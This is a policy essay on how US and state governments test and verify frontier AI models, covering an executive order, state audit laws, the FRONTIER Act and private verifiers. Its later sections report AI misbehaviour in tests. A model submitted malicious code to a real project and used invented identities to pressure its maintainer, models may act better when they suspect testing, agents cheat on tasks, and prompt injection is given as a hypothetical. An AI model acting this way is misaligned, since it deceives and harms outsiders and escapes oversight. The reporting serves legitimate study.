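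Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, must consult several other officials but makes the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use the framework to ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive it early.

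The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the definition. The 30 days run until the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners' head start may last, so a model could in principle stay with those partners indefinitely.

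The order also does not settle what happens if the 30 days run out while the testers and the developer still disagree. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the developer could apparently go ahead with the release, knowing that this might bring legal and financial trouble.

A White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework by its August deadline but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. More than two dozen organisations from left and right then asked the White House to publish it (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). By early September, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

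Large developers had an advantage because they had read the White House framework for testing AI models. Most open-source developers had not had a preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A small company preparing a powerful model therefore couldn't tell whether the framework would apply to it, while its larger competitors could plan around it. CBS News reported in September that the text was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Democrats in Washington were pressing for it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions*, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI depends on such sharing, so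 a restriction could affect its work.

Responsibility for AI within the government shifted again in October, when Trump gave the White House's AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, so its report is due in early February 2027. CAISI took a new name to match the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing. The center also continues to issue guidance, and a NIST notice invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

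### Whether the scheme is still voluntary

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its power over exports of sensitive technology to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned the department that foreign adversaries could get round the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Adam Conner writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from the public altogether.

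Two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

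The administration maintains that developers are free to decline. Section 3(c) of the order rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. Officials presented the framework as an invitation to developers when they completed it in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). In September, Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" by the industry, with the Justice Department and the FBI to deal with wrongdoing (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

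Conner argues that several steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The government sets a standard, decides who receives a model early, and tells the company when it may release the model to everyone else. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and Conner reads the export controls as an implicit threat to every later model. Because the rules are secret, an administration could also favour its friends. Conner imagines it accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee.

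Tillipman reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. The large developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell more, so a government preference can become a condition of winning contracts without any licensing law. Other developers had also seen the Pentagon declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. A court temporarily blocked that designation, but they had learned that defying the government could hurt them. On this account, the order's disclaimer can be sincere and still make little practical difference.

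Whether the critics are right depends on what "voluntary" means. A scheme is legally voluntary if nothing in it punishes refusal, and the published order meets that test. In practice, it is voluntary only if refusing leaves a developer no worse off than if nobody had asked. A developer that refuses might fairly lose the NSA's advice on its model's weaknesses. But losing its foreign customers as well, through an export order that the government would not otherwise have issued, would be a penalty for refusing.

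The evidence from June doesn't prove that the government punished a developer for staying out of the scheme. The framework did not yet exist, and Anthropic had publicly welcomed the order and had agreed in 2024 to share models with the government. The stated reason for the controls was a security problem, and the administration's allies denied that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had played a part. The episode does show that the government could take a model off the market without using the scheme and with only a vague public explanation.

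OpenAI's statements show that it agreed to the request reluctantly, but they do not explain why it agreed. It may have feared export controls, wanted government contracts or believed the request was reasonable. The evidence would be clearer if a developer declined to take part, released a powerful model anyway and suffered no retaliation.

One advantage of the administration's approach is speed. The executive order came less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Congress rarely moves that fast. The Congressional Research Service also sees a potential benefit in early notice, because it gives agencies time to test a model before the public can use it.

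Conner would still let the government stop a dangerous model. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Companies would have less freedom to refuse under such a law than under the order as written, but they would know the rules and could appeal, whereas the order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

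### The argument for an independent authority

The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models. The argument for one holds only if the government can hire people with the necessary expertise, the authority can get access to the models and resist pressure from both developers and politicians, and somebody will act on its findings.

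The government can probably hire enough experts if it pays for them. UK AISI and CAISI have both found people able to test frontier models. One objection is that skilled staff are scarce, expensive and easy to lose. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, CAISI's whole annual budget of $10 million would buy only 16 to 33 outside audits at AAL-1, or at most ten at AAL-2. These figures are a rough guide, because a public body's costs differ from an audit firm's.

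Other American agencies have lost expertise that took years to build. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three bodies responsible for setting up the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration. The order provides no new money for the work. These are reasons to doubt the present arrangements rather than the idea of public testing, because a legislature could fund a well-staffed authority.

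A testing authority must be able to obtain models and keep them secure. CAISI's agreements show that developers will share even versions without safeguards when relations are good, but a developer that expects poor results could decline. The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary participation may leave gaps for this reason. A law could close those gaps, as the AI Act attempts to do with fines.

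An authority that holds sensitive details of every leading model becomes an attractive target for foreign spies and criminals, and a single breach could expose several developers at once. Tests can also go wrong, as UK AISI found when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one. Testing on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of theft but give the developer more control over what testers see.

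Independence is the premise that the American record supports least. CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre might also be more reluctant to publish bad news.

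Developers also have influence. The order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and names no other outside group. Just Security argues that the largest companies may prefer such a scheme to general legislation because they expect to shape it and can present themselves as responsible partners while newcomers struggle to catch up. The cancelled ceremony suggests that a few telephone calls can have considerable influence. But OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so developers don't always want a weak tester. They may want one that is competent enough to reassure customers but can't stop a launch.

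Congress could give an authority its own legal mandate, several years' funding and a duty to publish. Protecting its head from dismissal would be harder. In Seila Law v. CFPB (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could remove the sole director of a consumer finance agency without cause, and similar protection for the sole director of an AI authority could be challenged on the same grounds. The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis but is not fully independent either, because it is part of the Commission, whose leaders also pursue industrial and trade policy.

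Even an independent authority would achieve little if nobody acted on its findings. The Associated Press report compares AI testing with that of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. A carmaker can't ignore a failure that breaches a standard. CAISI has no comparable standards to enforce, and the executive order doesn't specify what officials should do about a worrying result.

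A government can also fail in the opposite way, by acting before it has tested anything. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models before the new classified testing process could have begun. Its decision may have been right, but outsiders had no test result to judge it by. If a testing authority published its threshold in advance, it would be harder for officials to ignore a dangerous finding or to restrict a model on suspicion alone.

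### Public standards with secret annexes

Tillipman proposes dividing the work among several bodies. CAISI would publish common standards and a common method. Accredited outside assessors would test the models in secure facilities. The NSA would contribute what it knows about threats through a classified annex. Congress would have to give CAISI the resources and legal backing it lacks.

This division allows the standard to be less secret than the test. The public standard might define a covered model as one that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The annex would describe the particular network, the weaknesses planted in it and the methods that foreign attackers use. Developers couldn't train a model on the hidden test, but they could predict roughly where the threshold lay. Courts and Congress could ask whether officials had applied the standard fairly. Under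 the present order they can't see the threshold or the reasons for a designation.

The arrangement would also make political interference harder, because a president who replaced the head of CAISI would not control every assessor. Testing would continue even if one good team were lost.

The scheme's weak points are the classified annex and the assessors. If the annex determined most of the result, the published standard would reveal little about how models were judged. Someone with security clearance but no stake in the decision would need to check that the annex was consistent with the published standard. Having more assessors would also create more places from which a model could leak. If developers chose and paid the assessors, the assessors would face pressure to be lenient, which a public tester avoids.

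The Federation of American Scientists suggests getting round that last problem by using federally funded research centres as assessors. The centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, though involving them would take extra time and money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency. A rural hospital or a small bank could then find out how to qualify for early access, and would have grounds to complain if a better-connected rival received it first.

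## Private verifiers licensed by governments

Governments that can't staff a large testing authority could instead license and supervise private bodies that do the testing. Advocates call these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs).

In the basic model, the government sets an outcome and leaves the method open. Suppose a state decides that AI agents in hospitals must not corrupt patients' records more often than trained clerks do. It licenses several verifiers, and each writes its own criteria. One might test an agent on 10,000 old referral letters, while another might watch it at work for a month. The agent's supplier chooses a verifier and opens its systems to inspection. If the agent passes, the verifier issues a certificate, which it can later withdraw. The government checks the verifiers and can revoke the licence of any that certifies unsafe agents.

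Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation doesn't hold companies to those demands. Under their proposal, governments would require each AI company to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator that the company chooses.

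Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version of this arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that opted in and earned a certificate would gain protection from certain lawsuits. A voluntary scheme needs some such reward, because without one the strictest verifier may get no applicants.

### Illinois, California and Virginia

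Three states passed laws on AI verification in 2026. Illinois requires audits, California is setting up a voluntary system, and Virginia ordered a study.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July. It is the first state law to require outside audits of AI models, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each company must hire an independent auditor annually to check whether it follows its published safety framework and whether its internal controls work. Cooley, another law firm, notes that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although few such standards exist for frontier AI.

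The Illinois audit mainly tests whether a developer keeps its promises. If a developer promised to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge once a year, the auditor could confirm that it did so, even if monthly testing would be more sensible. The law limits this problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover, but the developer still sets most of the detail. Illinois also doesn't license the auditors, so it has adopted only part of the IVO model.

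The developer decides what to redact from the report, within legal limits, and must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper found no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. The attorney general, who enforces the law, may therefore not see the most serious findings before deciding whether to bring a case.

California took a different approach with SB 813 and AB 1405, both of which Governor Gavin Newsom has signed. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. SB 813 covers the standards auditors apply. The June version of the bill, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), provided for a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards. Auditors would use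 the minimum standard to check whether a system complies with state law, and the advanced standard to check whether it goes well beyond that. The state would designate auditors able to apply the advanced standard as IVOs.

California's scheme can cover almost any AI system, including the hospital's agent, whose supplier is far too small to fall under the Illinois law, but audits are voluntary. The June version also said that failing to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself make a company liable. A supplier that failed would face only the consequences that customers and insurers chose to impose.

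Industry groups had complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and that auditors had no common standards. The California Assembly committee saw this lack of a framework as the main reason earlier audit requirements had failed in the state. Setting up a registry and standards first is a reasonable response because a later law could then make audits compulsory. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. This objection has some merit because California's commission writes the standards itself, whereas the original model leaves that work to competing specialists. However, the June version let outside experts submit advanced standards for the commission to evaluate.

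The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, contained the most complete licensing plan. An applicant would have had to name each risk it wanted to verify, define an acceptable level of that risk and propose a way to measure it. The state's technology agency could then have licensed it for some risks and not others. The agency would have had to revoke the licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete, or if a system it had verified caused the kind of harm the verifier was meant to prevent.

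None of this survived in the law Virginia passed. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders the commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework. Fathom (2026), which promotes IVOs and sponsored California's SB 813, accurately announced that Virginia was the first state to "advance" the framework through legislation, but Virginia does not license any IVOs.

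| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Virginia SB 384 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Any AI system or model submitted for audit | Nobody |
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| What the auditor sees | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | No right of access listed in the committee's summary of SB 813 | Not applicable |
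| What is published | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The commission's standards; the same summary lists no duty to publish results | Not applicable |
| What follows a bad result | Fines if the developer broke the law: up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No liability under SB 813 for missing a standard alone | Not applicable |
| Start | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Commission due by July 2027 in the June version | Study due 1 November 2026 |

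### The Great American AI Act and its successor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the draft would have made CAISI the licensing body. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to hire a licensed IVO. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times CAISI's reported allocation.

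The sponsors introduced the draft's provisions on frontier AI as a separate bill on 23 July, and they explain their reasons in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) moves licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so accounts that name CAISI as the licensor describe the draft.

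The bill would require two kinds of check, depending on the developer's size. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. The IVO's assessment would include models the developer uses only in-house.

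Several provisions in the FRONTIER Act address weaknesses that make private audits unreliable. The IVO would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not withhold an unfavourable report. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to say so. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted report, and officials could read the full text and challenge the redactions. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and for renewable periods of 90 days under a final one.

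The bill's standard for passing is much less precise. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance that the model helps someone kill thousands of people. No settled method exists for estimating either, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

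The revocation rules would give verifiers a reason to report problems. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer did not carry out. The same rules could also lead an IVO to list every conceivable weakness to protect its licence, leaving officials to work out which ones matter.

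The House referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026). In late November the sponsors were still revising it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Smith (2026) explains in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. But the president, who favours light regulation, could still veto the bill, a constraint Londono (2026) emphasises in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

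### Federal efforts to override state laws

Federal law may displace state verification laws, which is known as pre-emption. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) invited comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

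None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to pre-empt state law. The administration can still sue states and withhold money from them, and these threats may discourage legislators even if the administration would eventually lose in court.

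Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the law in May before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have prompted the change, though the timing doesn't prove it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states had continued to pass AI laws despite the president's warning, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July.

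Congress has a much clearer power to override the states. The June draft would have pre-empted state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and set conditions for the AI they buy.

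The federal bill doesn't define "new", so lawyers could dispute whether the Illinois audit requirement would survive. California's scheme looks safer because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything. The dispute would matter to a frontier developer that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $400 million on AI development over three years. Illinois would require this company to undergo an audit and the federal bill would not, so it would face no compulsory audit if the bill overrode Illinois.

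In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. Illinois would cover some companies that the federal bill leaves out, while the federal bill would require a deeper examination of the largest ones. A court might have to compare the two laws provision by provision.

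The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a single national standard instead of differing state rules. The shortage of qualified auditors strengthens their case, because if three states each required an audit of the same model, they would use up experts who could be examining other models. But a federal standard that pre-empts state audits before any federal verifier is ready could leave developers with less outside scrutiny than they have now. Under the Act, very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable one was licensed.

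### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Ball's proposal would protect certified developers from tort claims (civil suits for compensation) when customers misuse their models. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but generally not the developer, even if better safeguards would have prevented the fraud. The protection would not cover developers that had acted recklessly or deceitfully.

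This would give developers a strong reason to volunteer. The published criteria for a certificate would also give them a clearer idea in advance of what the law expects. Under ordinary tort law, a court decides after an accident whether a developer took reasonable care, and a jury with no technical training may have to judge safeguards that were new when the developer built them.

The cost would fall on people like the pensioner, who may never recover the money from the fraudster. Lawsuits also let a claimant's lawyers demand internal documents, which may reveal a danger that the verifier missed. Most importantly, the developer would have less reason to care whether its verifier was accurate, because the certificate would protect it from a ruinous claim even if the inspection was poor.

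A legislature could offer weaker legal protection, such as a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. The pensioner would then have a harder case but could still win. Courts would continue to hear cases that might expose bad verification.

None of the 2026 laws gives developers immunity in return for a certificate. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a legal defence against some injury claims, but the June 2026 version contained no such protection.

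Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, people harmed when a catastrophic risk materialised could sue the IVO that had assessed the model only over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack would therefore have no claim against the IVO, even if the IVO had lied. The bill also sets fines for developers that break the verification rules, but none for verifiers.

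Without this immunity, few organisations might apply for a licence, because a verifier with a few million dollars in revenue could not survive a billion-dollar claim and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. But immunity removes a reason to be careful, so the government would have to rely heavily on its power to revoke licences to keep verifiers careful. Excluding deliberate deception from the immunity altogether would preserve more of that incentive, with little loss to honest verifiers.

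### Whether verifiers would compete on accuracy

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods of regulation. If two verifiers are equally good at spotting unsafe systems but one takes six weeks and the other six months, developers will choose the faster one. The slower verifier will have to improve, and the public will lose nothing.

A verifier can save time by checking less carefully. When developers choose and pay their verifiers, lenient verifiers attract business, as lenient auditors do. Competition improves verification only if verifiers gain more from being accurate than from being lenient.

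Credit rating agencies show how government-approved private verifiers can fail. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. From the 1970s, borrowers generally paid for the grades, while American regulators wrote the ratings of approved agencies into their rules. Borrowers therefore needed good ratings, accurate or not, and could hire whichever agency offered the best one. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), the official American inquiry into the crash of 2008, 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost that rating.

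Having more credit rating agencies didn't solve the problem. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied corporate bond ratings during the rise of Fitch, the third large agency. As Fitch gained market share, its two established rivals gave more generous ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

Supporters of IVOs can reply that the government would have more control over them than it had over the rating agencies. American law bars the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the methods behind credit ratings, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to submit their methods for approval before receiving a licence. Officials could reject a method if it was obviously too lenient. This is an improvement, but officials would also need to notice if a verifier applied a good method carelessly.

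Governments could not rely on accidents to reveal which verifiers are lax. Suppose a strict verifier certifies five systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, while a lax verifier certifies five with a 4% chance each. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 5% for the strict verifier's systems and 18% for the lax verifier's. After three years, the lax verifier would still have a slightly better than even chance of a clean record. Credit rating agencies' mistakes went uncorrected for years, even though bond defaults are far more common than AI catastrophes.

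The government would therefore have to test the verifiers directly. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. Its wording doesn't limit this work to the IVO that the developer hired, so a second verifier could examine the same model and explain any disagreement. Officials would still need enough expertise to judge which verifier was right, so licensing private bodies reduces the government's need for technical staff but doesn't remove it. The June draft's $100 million a year for CAISI would have helped, but the FRONTIER Act contains no comparable sum.

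Revoking a licence is also harder when there are few verifiers. If only two can assess the largest developers and one loses its licence, the other may not have enough staff to take on its clients. Officials might then tolerate poor work to keep the system running. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence. These reports would warn legislators of a shortage but would not create more verifiers.

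Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a public board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but Congress ordered a study instead and no assignment system followed. According to the California Assembly committee, Anthropic's 2026 policy framework suggests government grants or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. It would also leave evaluators largely free to publish their concerns, including about redactions. Assigning verifiers or funding them independently would make their income depend less on leniency, but neither would reward a verifier for finding problems that others miss.

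Someone has to measure how accurate verifiers are and publish the results. A licensing body could give every verifier the same set of models, some with planted flaws, and report how many flaws each verifier found and how many sound models it wrongly failed. A hospital could then give more weight to certificates from verifiers with good records, and developers that wanted the hospital's business would have a reason to hire those verifiers. California could try such tests on a small scale, since the June version of SB 813 let the commission run voluntary pilot programmes to evaluate its standards.

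## What publishing adversarial tests achieves and what it risks

After an adversarial test, the testers have to decide how much to disclose and to whom. Suppose a laboratory hides instructions in 500 referral letters and finds that 30 of them make a hospital's AI agent move a patient up the queue. The supplier could use those 30 letters to find and fix the flaw, but a patient who wanted to jump the queue could copy one.

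### How much to disclose, and to whom

The laboratory could announce only that it had tested the agent. It could add the scope of the test (the version, the number of letters and the safeguards in force). It could report the result, that 30 of 500 attempts, or 6%, succeeded. It could also explain its method, including how the testers worded and hid the instructions. The most sensitive material is the 30 successful letters and the record of the agent's harmful response to each one.

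An announcement that a test took place reveals little about the agent, but it lets outsiders ask for the result. Publishing the result without the test's scope can mislead them, because a 6% failure rate with every safeguard off is much less alarming than the same rate in normal use. Experts need the method to judge whether the test was fair, and at least some of the letters to check that the testers counted correctly.

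The supplier needs the full test record because it has to repair the agent. Other developers may need the method because their agents could have the same flaw. A hospital that already uses the agent needs the result and some way to protect itself until a fix arrives. A regulator may need the full record if it suspects the supplier of playing down the problem. The public usually needs only the scope, the result and an outline of the method.

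### How publication can change what developers do

Published test results can lead buyers to switch suppliers. A hospital choosing between an agent with a 6% failure rate and one with a 1% rate has a reason to prefer the second, provided that the test resembles its own work and no long contract ties it to the first. Suppliers also read each other's results, and one can't easily claim that 6% is the best anyone can do when a competitor has published 1%.

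Publishing a test gives regulators and courts evidence. If a patient is harmed and sues, a lawyer can use the test to argue that the supplier knew of the danger, or should have known. Researchers can repeat the test, and if they get a different result, such as 2% or 15%, everyone would have to re-examine the method. Inside the company, a safety engineer who has been asking for a two-week delay can cite a published figure rather than only their own concern.

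It is hard to show that any of this has happened in a particular case. Developers replace their models every few months anyway, and they often hear about a finding privately before the public does, so if a developer's next model does better, the publication may not be the reason.

### UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5

The fullest published record from 2026 concerns an accident during a test. In July, UK AISI was testing seven models on two simulated company networks by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

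UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, records that an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The institute also admitted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed.

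On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis. In UK AISI's, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident using a simulator in place of the internet. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work so far, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone. But it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

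They then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an innocent outsider whom the model could attack to make progress. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The report gives several reasons for buyers to be cautious about treating these figures as a ranking. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models did this much more often, so they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, so their rates might rise if an attack were easier.

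Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took the out-of-scope actions in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Deutscher's *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers suspect a kind of "momentum". On this hypothesis, the model takes its earlier actions and its own notes as signs that somebody has already approved what it is doing.

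XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. A customer who had read only the developer's analysis could have missed how uncertain the improvement is.

Some consequences are well documented. UK AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. The institute now requires staff to justify giving a model internet access in these tests, and requires monitoring during a test so that it can stop an agent in time. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity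 tests.

The company's own explanation is better evidence than timing alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of publication. Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). UK AISI could also have told the company about Mythos 5 privately.

### A cyber range and a public league table

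UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it unaided in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

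The models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A hospital with a competent security team can still conclude that skilled attacks are getting much cheaper and that it has less time to patch its systems than it thought, but not that any subscriber can break into its network for $168. The institute also concluded that the test supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models, so readers no longer have to rely on OpenAI's assessment alone. The report came out only a few days ago, so it is too early to tell whether anyone has acted on it.

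The same week, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which publicly compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks, based on 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

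Google's two models are so far apart that a buyer would learn very little from a company average. The small differences at the top deserve less weight, since another 25 scenarios might reverse the order of the first two, but they are unlikely to erase a gap between 1% and 50%. The tracker is also too new to have a record of changing what anyone buys or how any developer trains its models.

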